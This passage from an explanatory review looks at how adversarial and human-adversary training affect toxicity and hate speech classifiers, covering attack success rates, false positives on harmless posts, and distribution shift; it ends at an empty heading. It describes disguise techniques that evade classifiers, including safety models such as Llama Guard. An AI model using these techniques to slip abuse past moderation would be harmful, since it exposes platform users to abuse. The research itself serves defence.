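Part of BERT's gain came from flagging more comments overall, including harmless ones. On altered Jigsaw comments, its recall rose from 60% to 77%, but its F1 score rose only from 0.596 to 0.614, which implies that precision fell from about 59% to 51%. When the test used only altered characters, recall rose from 61% to 70% but F1 fell from 0.600 to 0.588. Retraining still improved the classifier, raising its area under the curve (AUC) from 0.901 to 0.940. AUC is the probability that a harmful comment scores above a harmless one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. A platform concerned about false positives could raise its threshold and keep some of the improvement, but it would lose some recall.

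These results date from the first years of BERT. A more recent experiment on Korean found a stronger recovery. Lee and colleagues tested a multilingual classifier that had an F1 of 95.1 on plain sentences and 53.7 on disguised ones. Training on disguised sentences raised its F1 on disguised sentences to 89.6 and on plain sentences slightly, to 96.3. Two classifiers that started from English models improved on disguised sentences from 70.0 to 85.0 and from 65.9 to 71.7.

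The Korean test was fairly easy. The same fixed rules produced the disguises in both the training and test data, much like the 2018 digit swap. Half of the sentences were toxic, and language experts had kept only 2,294 of 7,555 candidate pairs, which removed most of the unclear cases that moderators see every day.

For Polish, the protection was partial. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training data included letters swapped for digits or for look-alikes from other alphabets, and words stripped of their accents. On 520 Polish prompts, its macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over types of harm) was 0.496. Look-alike letters lowered this only to 0.477, but digits lowered it to 0.415, although the classifier had trained on both. These figures don't show how much loss the training prevented.

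A commercial system also provides some indirect evidence. In 2017 another team published nine abusive sentences with misspellings, stray spaces and punctuation that fooled Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxicity. The sentences scored 0.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same sentences a year later, the average was 0.72, and they concluded that Google had updated the system. Outsiders can't tell whether Google did this by adversarial training, by correcting spelling or in some other way.

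### What changes when the attacker can try again

Bespalov and colleagues looked for new alterations after the retraining, which nobody had done in the tests so far. They ran ToxicTrap again on the retrained classifier, so that the generator could search for a new disguise for every harmful post the classifier caught. Zhu and colleagues, who compiled *TaeBench*, instead used a stored file of altered comments that had fooled other classifiers, and the retrained one only had to recognise them.

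| Test after retraining | Classifier and data | Share that got through before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New search | BERT, tweets | 72% | 11% |
| New search | DistilBERT, Jigsaw, harmful or harmless | 99% | 60% |
| New search | DistilBERT, Jigsaw, several types of harm | 99% | 72% |
| Stored file | DistilBERT, Jigsaw | 75% | 15% |
| Stored file | Detoxify, Jigsaw | 54% | 23% |

The second and fourth rows both concern DistilBERT on Jigsaw comments, and ToxicTrap had produced about two thirds of the raw material for the stored file. Judged by the stored file, retraining had nearly solved the problem. Against a new search, six in ten of the comments that the classifier caught could still get through, though the search needed about 104 queries per comment instead of 48. The stored file is a reasonable guide to users who copy a disguise that worked elsewhere, but a poor guide to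 users who can see what the platform removes and adjust.

The result for tweets is the most quoted and probably the least typical. About 83% of the training tweets were offensive or hateful. A classifier trained mostly on harmful posts tends to label doubtful posts harmful, which makes it hard to disguise a harmful post as harmless. Adding thousands of altered harmful tweets strengthens that tendency. The retrained classifier's F1 score on ordinary tweets was 0.74, compared with 0.73 before, but those test tweets had the same high share of harmful content. Bespalov and colleagues did not test whether the retrained classifier wrongly flagged altered harmless tweets. On a forum where one post in a hundred is harmful, an attack success rate of 11% could come with many false positives.

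### The cost on ordinary posts

Retraining lowered BERT's F1 score on unaltered comments by 4.6% on Jigsaw, from 0.685 to 0.653, and by 6.2% on OffensEval, according to Kurita and colleagues. They suspect that the classifier was fitted too closely to the artificial alterations. On Jigsaw, recall barely moved (91.4% to 90.4%), so nearly all of the loss was in precision, which fell from about 55% to 51%. For every 1,000 toxic comments in the data, the retrained classifier would wrongly flag about 865 harmless ones, up from about 755. Reviewers would have about 15% more harmless comments to clear, or the platform would wrongly delete about 15% more.

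Other experiments found a smaller loss or none. Lee and colleagues' classifiers did slightly better on plain sentences after training on disguised ones. The retrained classifiers in *TaeBench* lost less than two points of F1. In the ToxicTrap experiment, training on examples from one generator left scores on ordinary tweets and comments as good as before. Training on examples from five generators produced the classifier that was hardest to fool, but lowered recall on ordinary tweets from 71% to 64%.

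The cost can also depend on the dataset. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used two datasets to compare FGM, which shifts embeddings, with adding altered texts to the training data. They applied both methods to BERT and to RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. The altered test texts had fooled the original classifiers, so accuracy on them was practically zero before adversarial training. All figures in the table are percentages.

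| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary texts, no adversarial training | Ordinary texts, FGM | Ordinary texts, added examples | Altered texts, FGM | Altered texts, added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 | 95.0 | 88.7 | 42.7 | 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 35.0 | 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 38.7 | 58.9 |

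On ToxiGen, added examples were the better choice for both models and did not reduce accuracy. On Jigsaw, they lowered accuracy by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right 92.1% of the time, and both retrained classifiers fell below that. RoBERTa misclassified 16.4% of the comments, so even if it missed every toxic one, it must also have flagged more than 9% of the harmless ones.

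The Jigsaw figures that make FGM look like the safer method come from the best pass through the training data, and accuracy on altered comments collapsed with further training. RoBERTa's fell from 69% after the first pass to 12% after the second, and BERT's collapsed later.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to the models' attention heads, the many small components that each set how much one word influences the reading of another. The Jigsaw classifiers relied heavily on one head. Switching it off in RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, while switching off any single head in the ToxiGen classifiers lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. They argue that on Jigsaw the embedding shifts act mainly through this one head, which makes training unstable, whereas a classifier that relies on many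 heads can train on altered examples without becoming less accurate on ordinary ones.

The explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to confirm it, and these two differ in other ways. People wrote the Jigsaw comments, while a language model wrote the ToxiGen statements. The altered texts differ too. The generator made toxic comments pass as harmless and harmless ones look toxic. It started from 7,400 Jigsaw comments, of which 583 were toxic, and fooled BERT with altered versions of 5,026 of them. At least 88% of those 5,026 were therefore harmless comments that BERT flagged after the changes. Accuracy on this set mainly measures whether a classifier leaves altered harmless comments alone, rather than whether it catches disguised abuse.

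### When disguise comes to mean harm

Adversarial training can make a classifier treat unusual spelling itself as a sign of harm, because of the mix of examples in the training data. For example, a hypothetical forum has 10,000 labelled posts, 1,000 of them harmful, and 5% of both the harmful and harmless posts contain an accidental misspelling. The table shows the effect of adding disguised copies.

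| Disguised copies added | Misspelled harmful posts | Misspelled harmless posts | Share of misspelled posts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 1,000 harmful posts | 1,050 | 450 | 70% |
| 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless posts | 1,050 | 1,450 | 42% |
| All 10,000 posts | 1,050 | 9,450 | 10% |

When developers disguise only the harmful posts in the training data, seven in ten misspelled posts there are harmful, and the classifier can lower its loss by treating misspelling as a sign of harm. On the forum, nine in ten misspelled posts are still harmless. The harmful share will be higher if many users disguise abuse, but it will rarely match the share in the training data.

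Detoxify's false positives on altered harmless comments fit this explanation, since they rose sharply after training on disguised toxic comments alone and fell again once Zhu and colleagues balanced the mixture. DistilBERT started with a higher rate but followed the same pattern, wrongly flagging 56% of such comments before adversarial training, 75% after training on disguised toxic comments alone, and 53% after balancing. Balancing weakened protection only slightly. DistilBERT missed 16.3% of the altered toxic comments, up from 14.6% with disguised toxic comments alone, and Detoxify missed about 23% with either mixture.

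*TaeBench* had 197,734 altered toxic Jigsaw comments for training but only 1,510 altered harmless ones, about 130 to 1, and could balance them only by repeating the harmless ones. Running ToxicTrap's variants on harmless comments until a classifier flagged them took about 406 hours, compared with 30 hours for the toxic comments. Quality filters then removed 96% of the altered harmless texts from all the attack methods.

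Developers can reduce computation by skipping the search for adversarial examples, if they accept easier ones. Lee and colleagues applied the same disguise to both sentences in each pair, one toxic and one neutral, so that the disguise carried no information about the label. Their F1 scores on disguised text also count false positives on disguised neutral sentences, which an attack success rate leaves out, so the rise to 89.6 is better evidence than a fall in attack success alone.

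Disguising every training post can make a classifier worse when harmful posts are rare, because most of the disguised copies are then harmless. In one of Gröndahl and colleagues' datasets, only 6% of the tweets were hateful, and most of the rest were offensive but not hateful. Retraining a word-based classifier on padded tweets from this dataset lowered its score on hateful tweets padded with harmless words from 0.45 to 0.30, and on those padded with common English words from 0.48 to 0.44. The other six classifiers all improved after retraining against added words. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the drop to the imbalance, since a classifier trained on added words that appear mostly in non-hateful tweets will learn to treat them as a sign that a tweet isn't hateful.

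A low miss rate on disguised abuse is weak evidence that a classifier works unless someone has also measured its false positives on disguised harmless posts. Zhu and colleagues measured both on existing systems, without retraining them. Llama Guard, a safety model, wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the disguised harmless Jigsaw comments but missed 77% of the disguised toxic ones. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that relied on GPT-3.5 in this test, missed only 9% of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Both systems are now several generations old, so only the trade-off is still of interest.

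Misspelling is common among people who mean no harm, including children and people writing in a second language. Dialect raises a similar problem, which the filters that clean up generated examples may worsen. One of the filters behind *TaeBench* discards texts with poor grammar, including nouns and verbs that don't agree. Several English dialects have their own agreement rules, so the filter probably removes comments written in them. It discarded 17% of the altered harmless comments left after duplicates were removed, but only 11% of the altered toxic ones. A classifier would then train on fewer of the harmless examples that could protect speakers of those dialects.

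Reclaimed words are insults that the people they once targeted now use for themselves. Training on examples from a generator that swaps words can make a classifier handle them worse, because the generator copies the original label even when it is wrong. Bespalov and colleagues print a tweet that uses a reclaimed word and seems to ask for more gay women characters in a story. The dataset labels it harmful. ToxicTrap changed the word to "curious" in one version and "cheerful" in another, and both versions got past the classifier. Retraining on them without a human check would teach the classifier that a sentence about cheerful women is abuse.

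Platforms' rules often permit such language. Twitch, a live-streaming service, allows some otherwise banned words when the speaker clearly means them as empowering or affectionate, according to the policy quoted in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). A classifier that sees only the text has trouble judging what the speaker means. Even without adversarial training, Perspective scored "You are great" at 0.03 and the same sentence with a swear word added at 0.82.

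None of the retraining experiments described here counted false positives separately for dialects or reclaimed words, so they don't show how large the effect is. A platform could measure it with little effort by running the old and retrained classifiers on the same harmless posts from the communities concerned, in their original wording, and comparing how many each one flags.

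## Does it help against disguises it has never seen?

Users who notice that a platform now catches their misspellings can switch to another disguise. Experiments on familiar alterations are a poor guide to how well the classifier will catch it. Against unseen attacks, protection ranges from almost complete to almost none. It depends a lot on how much the new attack differs from the old ones, and an attack with a new name can be very similar to an old one.

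### A new attack made of familiar parts

Bespalov and colleagues report the best result. They trained a BERT classifier of tweets on altered examples from five published attacks, then tested it against ToxicTrap, an attack not used in the training. ToxicTrap succeeded on 6% of the harmful tweets, compared with 72% before adversarial training. It succeeded on 11% against a classifier trained on ToxicTrap's own output.

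An unfamiliar attack should be harder to stop than a familiar one, but the five attacks together cover nearly everything in ToxicTrap, which may explain the better score.

| What ToxicTrap does | How many of the five training attacks do the same |
|---|---|
| Inserts, deletes and swaps letters | Two |
| Replaces characters with look-alikes | One |
| Swaps a word for one of its 20 nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings | One, and two more use the same embeddings with 5 or 50 neighbours |
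| Rejects results too unlike the original sentence | Three |
| Tries first the words whose removal changes the score most | All five rank words, by slightly different measures |

Only the exact order in which ToxicTrap tries words and the way it combines its changes remain new. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that an unseen attack may share patterns with the ones in the mixture. The mixture probably also contained more altered tweets than the single-attack version, because each of the five attacks added its own batch.

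The protection also lowered recall on unaltered tweets from 0.71 to 0.64. This figure is an average over harmless, offensive and hateful tweets, so some of the loss may come from harmless tweets that the classifier now flags. Each group counts for a third of the average, so if the whole loss came from harmless tweets, recall on them would have fallen by about 21 percentage points.

### Misspellings from real users

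Two of the five attacks, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, misspell words by rule. To check whether people write these misspellings, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, generated each attack's variants of about 3,000 offensive words and searched for them in 34 million comments from news sites. They found about 7% of TextBugger's variants and 0.3% of DeepWordBug's. Most of the misspellings that a classifier learns from these attacks are therefore ones people hardly ever use.

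Le and colleagues' own method, ANTHRO, starts from real posts instead. It gives each word a code based on its opening letters and the sound of its consonants, and treats look-alike symbols as the letters they resemble. It groups two spellings if they share a code and differ by only a few edits, as "republican" and "republikan" do. ANTHRO extracted more than 600,000 alterations from 18 million texts. The news comments contained 56% of its variants of the offensive words.

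In the first test of adversarial training, the attacker used the alterations from the 18 million texts. The defender collected alterations from the separate set of news comments and retrained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of altered and ordinary examples. In a second test, the attacker could also use TextBugger's invented misspellings. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on two datasets.

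| Classifier | Wikipedia comments, real alterations | Cyberbullying posts, real alterations | Wikipedia comments, real and invented | Cyberbullying posts, real and invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 72 | 71 | 82 | 88 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 41 | 35 | 72 | 67 |
| Classifier that reads only sound codes | 14 | 15 | 86 | 92 |

Training on one group of people's misspellings roughly halved the success of attacks that used another group's. The two sources probably share many misspellings, so the attacker's dictionary was only partly new to the classifier. Most of the gain disappeared once the attacker added invented spellings.

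The classifier in the last row processes words by their sound and ignores their spelling. Alterations that kept the sound had almost no effect on it, but it was very vulnerable to those that changed the sound. Adversarial training has a similar limit, because its guarantee covers only variants in the set S.

These attackers searched for the spelling that worked best. Many users probably just type a familiar misspelling. *NoisyHate*, by Ye and colleagues, comes closer to that case. Each of its comments has one misspelled word, drawn more or less at random from ANTHRO's collection. All the comments are toxic, so a classifier's accuracy on them is its recall. Google's Perspective caught 81% of the original comments and 67% of the misspelled ones. None of the other models caught more than 56% of the misspelled comments, although one, a RoBERTa classifier, had caught 92% of the originals.

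Perspective's lead may be partly due to the test's design, because Ye and colleagues used a BERT classifier to choose which word to misspell. As Gröndahl and colleagues had found in 2018, published disguises no longer worked well on Perspective. Four sentences that had once scored 0.07 to 0.27 scored 0.55 to 0.88 by 2022. One ordinary misspelling still lowered Perspective's recall by 14 points.

### People as the adversary

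ANTHRO's alterations are real, but they are all respellings. People can also reword an insult to avoid the offending word. Human-adversary training adds such rewordings to the training data over repeated rounds. In each round, people write posts that fool the current model, and developers retrain it on those posts.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the classifier would rate as safe but that would be out of place in a friendly chat with a new acquaintance. Workers could earn five points, with two tries at each, and saw the classifier's verdict after every try. The researchers retrained the classifier after collecting 1,000 messages, then repeated the process for a total of three rounds. The share of submitted messages that got past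 the classifier fell from 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third. These figures are the relevant ones because the workers wrote new messages against each version of the classifier.

Some of the improvement might come from having more data of any kind. To check, Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages.

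| Training data | Round 1 messages | Round 2 messages | Round 3 messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 |
| Plus 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 69 | 32 | 14 | 82 |
| Plus round 1 | 72 | 0 | 32 | 81 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 79 | 64 | 0 | 79 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 78 | 62 | 60 | 78 |

The original classifier and the latest one necessarily score zero, because a message entered the data only if it had fooled both. The second row is more informative because it shows that extra offensive messages helped a good deal against the first round but hardly at all against the third, when workers had to be more inventive.

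The last column shows a growing problem with false alarms. After three rounds, precision on Wikipedia comments had fallen from 85% to 71%, while recall had risen from 82% to 86%. For every 1,000 toxic comments, the classifier would wrongly flag about 345 harmless ones, compared with 140 before and about 180 after training on the ordinary messages instead. Dinan and colleagues took all their harmless examples from polite conversations about people's hobbies, and nobody tried to write a harmless message that looked offensive. Training therefore did little to teach the classifier to tell such messages from offensive ones. A similar problem arises when developers disguise only the harmful posts.

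In a fourth round, the task changed to continuing a conversation. Workers' average score rose from 1.6 points to 2.9, although the classifier had by then trained on everything from the first three rounds. In one exchange, somebody says they love to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count. No single word in that reply is offensive, and a classifier given only the reply lacks the remark it refers to. After retraining on such messages, a version that also received the earlier turns scored an F1 of 66, compared with 59 for one that received only the last message.

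### Four rounds against hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, used the same procedure on hate speech, with more care over the harmless examples. They trained 20 annotators, who wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds. The classifier was a RoBERTa model first trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. Annotators could fool it with hate that it passed or harmless text that it flagged. From the second round on, half the entries were copies of other entries, edited just enough to reverse the label, for example by turning an attack on a minority into a complaint about the local council.

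| Round | All entries that fooled the classifier | Hateful entries it passed | Harmless entries it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's running text swaps the last two columns, but only this order fits the totals and the rates for each type of hate.

The overall error rate, which is the figure people usually quote, halved. But after the first retraining, the classifier got no better at catching new hateful entries, and the later gains came entirely from fewer mistakes on harmless ones. The annotators were also improving, and from the third round they took their ideas from real hate sites. The steady miss rate may therefore hide some progress, because this measure can't separate improvement in the classifier from the increasing difficulty of the entries.

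How often the classifier was fooled depended at least as much on the type of hate as on the round. Threats fooled it 18% of the time, dehumanising descriptions 25%, indirect hostility 46%, and praise for hateful groups or people 55%.

Vidgen and colleagues also set aside a test set from each round, so a classifier can be tested on rounds it has not trained on. The scores are macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text.

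| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| Plus round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Training on the first round of entries doubled the classifier's score on that round's own test but did not improve its scores on rounds 3 and 4. Adding the second round raised its scores on both unseen rounds by about 14 points, to roughly the level it reached on round 2. The second round introduced the edited copies and gave annotators a list of known weak points to target. Because both changes came at once, it is unclear which helped more, but 11,000 entries written freely against the classifier were evidently not enough on their own.

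### Testing one ability at a time

Entries written by the same team for the same task may resemble each other across rounds, so an outside test is useful. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short posts in 29 groups, each of which tests a single ability. The groups draw on earlier research and on interviews with 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen groups contain hateful posts, including five with spelling disguises. The other eleven contain harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to object to it.

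The tests revealed weaknesses that ordinary test data had missed. A BERT classifier trained on tweets caught 89% of plain statements of hatred, but only 48% of hateful posts that replaced letters with digits and 44% of those that added spaces between letters. Perspective caught more of these disguised posts, at 68% and 74% respectively. However, it correctly allowed only 4% of sentences that deny a hateful claim, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

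On HateCheck, the accuracy of Vidgen and colleagues' classifier rose from 60% before the first round to 95% at the end, compared with 77% for Perspective. After one round of retraining, the classifier correctly labeled 91% of the hateful posts but only 67% of the harmless ones. It was also only in later rounds that the two scores became similar.

The rise to 95% is probably the strongest evidence that training against human adversaries transfers to posts written for another purpose, but HateCheck was not a fully independent test. Two researchers worked on both projects, and in the second round annotators received a list of weak points that covers many of the failures HateCheck tests for. Vidgen and colleagues found 21 entries that matched HateCheck posts apart from capitals and punctuation, which is too few to explain the result, but the overlap in ideas is harder to measure. Röttger and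 colleagues warn that a good score shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses. HateCheck is also a fixed set of posts, so it contains no disguises that users have invented since.

### A disguise nobody had covered

In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier against a disguise outside its training data, emoji. The classifier had trained on the public datasets and all four rounds of text. Ten annotators tried to fool it with posts containing emoji, and more than 60% of their entries succeeded. The success rate had been 28% in the last round of text and 55% in the first, before any adversarial training. The classifier's F1 was 0.85 on the text test sets and 0.49 on the emoji test sets.

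The classifier caught 33% of hateful statements in which an emoji stood for the targeted group, and nearly all of the same statements with the group spelled out. When emoji replaced both the group and the hostile word, it caught 3%. Four rounds of training against human opponents had made it much better at classifying sentences, but it hadn't learned what the emoji meant because almost none of its training data contained them.

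Adding about 2,000 entries, one week's work, raised the F1 score on emoji to 0.77 and left the score on text almost unchanged at 0.84. Two more rounds brought no measurable improvement. When a classifier's training data lacks a whole class of disguise, a small number of good examples seems to help a lot, provided that somebody has noticed the gap.

Two of the three retrained versions still flagged more than half of neutral sentences such as "My new manager is a woman", which contain no emoji. On a forum where people mention who they are, these false flags would silence more harmless users than the number of abusers the emoji attack would let through.

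### What transfers between kinds of disguise

A German project offers a closer look at which training examples help against which disguises. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, built a dataset of 10,996 examples called GAHD. They varied the method in each round, because annotators run out of ideas:

1. Annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the classifier, and 41% of their examples did.
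2. Software translated English entries from Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, and annotators checked the ones that fooled the German classifier.
3. The classifier read a million sentences from newspapers, and annotators checked those it flagged as hateful. Almost all were false alarms.
4. Annotators edited difficult examples from the earlier rounds to reverse their label.

Macro F1 on GAHD's test set rose from 0.62 to 0.82. The score rose by nearly as much on German test posts from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which adapts the HateCheck tests to ten languages, but fell slightly on ordinary posts from the web.

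To compare the methods fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues then added 800 examples from one round at a time. Accuracy on the German HateCheck posts changed by −2 to +3 points. When they drew the 800 examples from all four rounds, accuracy rose by 10 points. Since the quantity was the same, the gain came from variety, which is consistent with the jump in Vidgen and colleagues' second round.

The spelling tests are the most informative about unfamiliar disguises, because few of the annotators' examples relied on spelling. The table gives the share of disguised hateful posts that the classifier caught.

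| Disguise | Web data only | Plus 800 examples from round 1 | Plus all of GAHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 96% | 87% | 82% |
| Missing letters | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| Missing spaces | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Extra spaces | 48% | 32% | 70% |
| Digits for letters | 90% | 77% | 93% |

Training on examples that people had written to fool the classifier made it worse at detecting hate under all five spelling disguises. Training on the full dataset improved detection for four of them and worsened it for the fifth. The losses seem to have occurred because the original classifier caught misspelled hate partly by flagging almost anything about protected groups, including nearly two thirds of neutral sentences that merely mentioned one. Training on the 800 examples from round 1 cut those false alarms to 18%, but the classifier also missed some disguised hate that it had previously caught by overflagging.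 A classifier can therefore look robust to an unseen disguise simply because it flags too many harmless posts.

### Why people find failures that generators miss

A generator starts from an existing post and changes it within fixed limits. ToxicTrap can change "You are a fool" to "You are a nincompoop" but not to "Thinking was never your strong suit". People can write an entirely different sentence because they start from what they want to say.

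Dinan and colleagues compared messages from workers who had to beat the classifier with messages from workers who did not, labelling 100 of each.

| Feature of the message | No classifier to beat | Classifier to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

The samples are small, so the lesser differences could be chance, but they all point the same way, and a count of all the messages confirms the two clearest changes. The word "not" appeared in 10% of offensive messages in the third round and in 3% of the ordinary ones. After seeing the classifier reject a rude word, people switched to offensive meanings that depend on the whole sentence, which generators that swap letters and synonyms cannot produce.

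People also notice when an edit changes the meaning. An annotator who turns an insult into a compliment can label the result harmless, whereas a generator keeps the old label. The edited copies in Vidgen and colleagues' dataset depend on this ability.

A language model can now do part of the annotators' work. The machine paraphrases that Liu and colleagues used for training include the full rewordings that ToxicTrap's limits exclude, but the model wrote them without seeing the detector's verdicts, so it did not search for weak points as the annotators did. A model that saw each verdict and tried again would be a closer substitute, without the annotators' fatigue.

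The experiments with human adversaries here ended in 2024, and their classifiers are old. In Goldzycher and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 with five examples in its instructions scored 0.83 on GAHD without retraining, about the same as the retrained classifier. GPT-4 is itself several generations behind today's models. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 on misspelled Korean and Polish text tested classifiers only on the kinds of disguise they had trained on, so the results don't show whether the training helps against unfamiliar ones.

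### What paid annotators leave out

Annotators paid £16 an hour to write hate speech are imitating the people who post it, and their imitation leaves out things that matter on an anonymous forum.

Forum users can rely on private jokes and code words that took months to develop, while annotators write for the classifier and for a colleague who will check the label. An annotator can't produce "teapot" as an insult unless some community already uses it that way. Vidgen and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by sending annotators to hateful forums for inspiration and having every borrowed idea rewritten before use. Agreement on the labels then fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Much of the new material was indirect hostility, which people disagree about, and a classifier can't learn a clear boundary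 from disputed labels.

Other projects avoided the problem by leaving such posts out. Goldzycher and colleagues told annotators to write examples that were clearly hateful or clearly not. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. These rules are sensible for a dataset, but a user who wants to stay on a platform has good reason to write in this grey area.

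Annotators also put in less effort than a determined attacker would. Dinan and colleagues' workers had two tries for each point, and the points were worth no money. Someone with a grudge can keep trying for weeks and share what works. Annotators may also take shortcuts. Vidgen and colleagues had to ban theirs from reusing one sentence with only the targeted group changed, because it reliably fooled the model. Kirk and colleagues warn that annotators eventually run out of ideas and write simpler, less realistic posts.

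The small number of writers may be the most serious limit. Training, supervising and supporting annotators is expensive, so the hate speech projects employed only 9 to 20 each. Every writer has habits, and a classifier can learn those instead of learning to recognise hate. Vidgen and colleagues saw this in their second round, when their classifier scored well if the same annotators wrote the training and test entries but did substantially worse on entries from annotators whose work it had not trained on. Afterwards, about half of each test set came from such annotators, but on an anonymous forum nearly every post comes from someone whose writing was not in the training data.

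## Does the protection carry over to new content?

Even if a forum's users never invent a new disguise, they will write about new events and new people. This difference between the posts a classifier was trained on and those it later moderates is called distribution shift. It may make the classifier less accurate on undisguised posts. Protection against disguises may also cover only the kind of post used in training, and later training on ordinary posts may remove it. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy on undisguised posts many times, but there is much less evidence about the protection itself.

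### Ordinary accuracy on another dataset

Before trying any disguises, Gröndahl and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained on one dataset work on another. One of their four datasets contains personal attacks from Wikipedia, and the other three contain tweets. The table gives the macro F1 for one classifier trained on each dataset, with the score on its own test set in bold.

| Training data | Wikipedia attacks | Hateful tweets | Racist or sexist tweets | Tweets against refugees and Muslims |
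|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | **0.86** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.11 | **0.70** | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Racist or sexist tweets | 0.14 | 0.28 | **0.83** | 0.44 |
| Tweets against refugees and Muslims | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | **0.81** |

The classifiers scored from 0.70 to 0.86 on data from the source they were trained on and from 0.11 to 0.51 on data from other sources. Some of the low scores are worse than a classifier would get by flagging nothing. About 12% of the Wikipedia comments are attacks, so flagging no comments would score 0.47 and flagging every comment would score about 0.11. The classifiers trained on tweets must therefore have flagged most of the ordinary Wikipedia comments.

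Part of the problem is that the datasets define harm differently. The "hateful tweets" dataset counts a tweet as harmful only if it is hateful, and more than three quarters of its tweets are offensive without being hateful. Gröndahl and colleagues ran such offensive tweets through five classifiers trained on other data, and four of them labeled between 60% and 77% of the tweets hateful. The fifth, trained on tweets against refugees and Muslims, labeled only 11% hateful, but that was because more than 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and its training had linked unknown words with harmless text. Its score of 0.13 on Wikipedia is therefore hard to explain, since it implies that the classifier labeled too many harmless comments as harmful, so the Wikipedia column deserves some caution.

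The design of the classifier mattered much less than the data. When Gröndahl and colleagues retrained four designs on each dataset, all four scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on three of the datasets and between 0.63 and 0.70 on the hateful tweets. A platform can therefore expect decent accuracy if it labels enough of its own posts, but it can't rely on a classifier that did well on another platform's posts.

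Newer models transfer better, but *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure of hate speech detectors. Its remedy is to train on posts that a language model writes in the voices of many invented people. The best classifiers trained this way reached an F1 above 70% on three of four outside datasets, although those datasets label hate differently. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Bangla models that do well on standard test sets get much worse on implicit hate that relies on sarcasm or emoji. It attributes this to the models' reliance on keywords and slang particular to one dataset.

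### When the same words come to mean something else

New content can differ from old content in two ways. People may write about unfamiliar subjects, so that the classifier has little to go on, or they may use familiar words in a new sense, so that what it learned is now wrong. Omar and Mohaisen express the second case as

    P_t(y | x) ≠ P_n(y | x)

where x is a post, y its label, t the training data and n the new data. The same text now has a different chance of being harmful.

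Suppose 400 posts in a forum's training data contain the word "teapot" and 4 of them are insults. The classifier learns that the word is practically harmless. Then a joke spreads, "teapot" becomes a name for a fool, and 240 of the next 400 posts with the word are insults. Nobody has altered the word, so there is no perturbation for adversarial training to prepare for. The training may even make matters worse, because a well-balanced mixture includes altered copies of harmless posts, still labeled harmless, so the classifier will also have learned to let "teap0t" through.

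Real words change this way too. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which used to mean only ham and became a political insult in Britain. Some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. Reclaimed words become less offensive.

A classifier can perform worse on a new target even if the insults stay the same. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that general hate speech and misogyny share some signals, but that a classifier that recognises hate speech overall won't necessarily recognise each form of it equally well. A classifier trained mostly on hatred of one group may have learned to rely on the group's name as well as the hostility.

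Classifiers also learn words tied to passing events. In *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020), the word "kat" was one of the strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet. Some of the tweets came from an argument about a television programme with a host called Kat, and many of the attacks on her were rude but not sexist. The word helped on test tweets from the same weeks, but it would be useless or misleading elsewhere.

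### How much is lost over time

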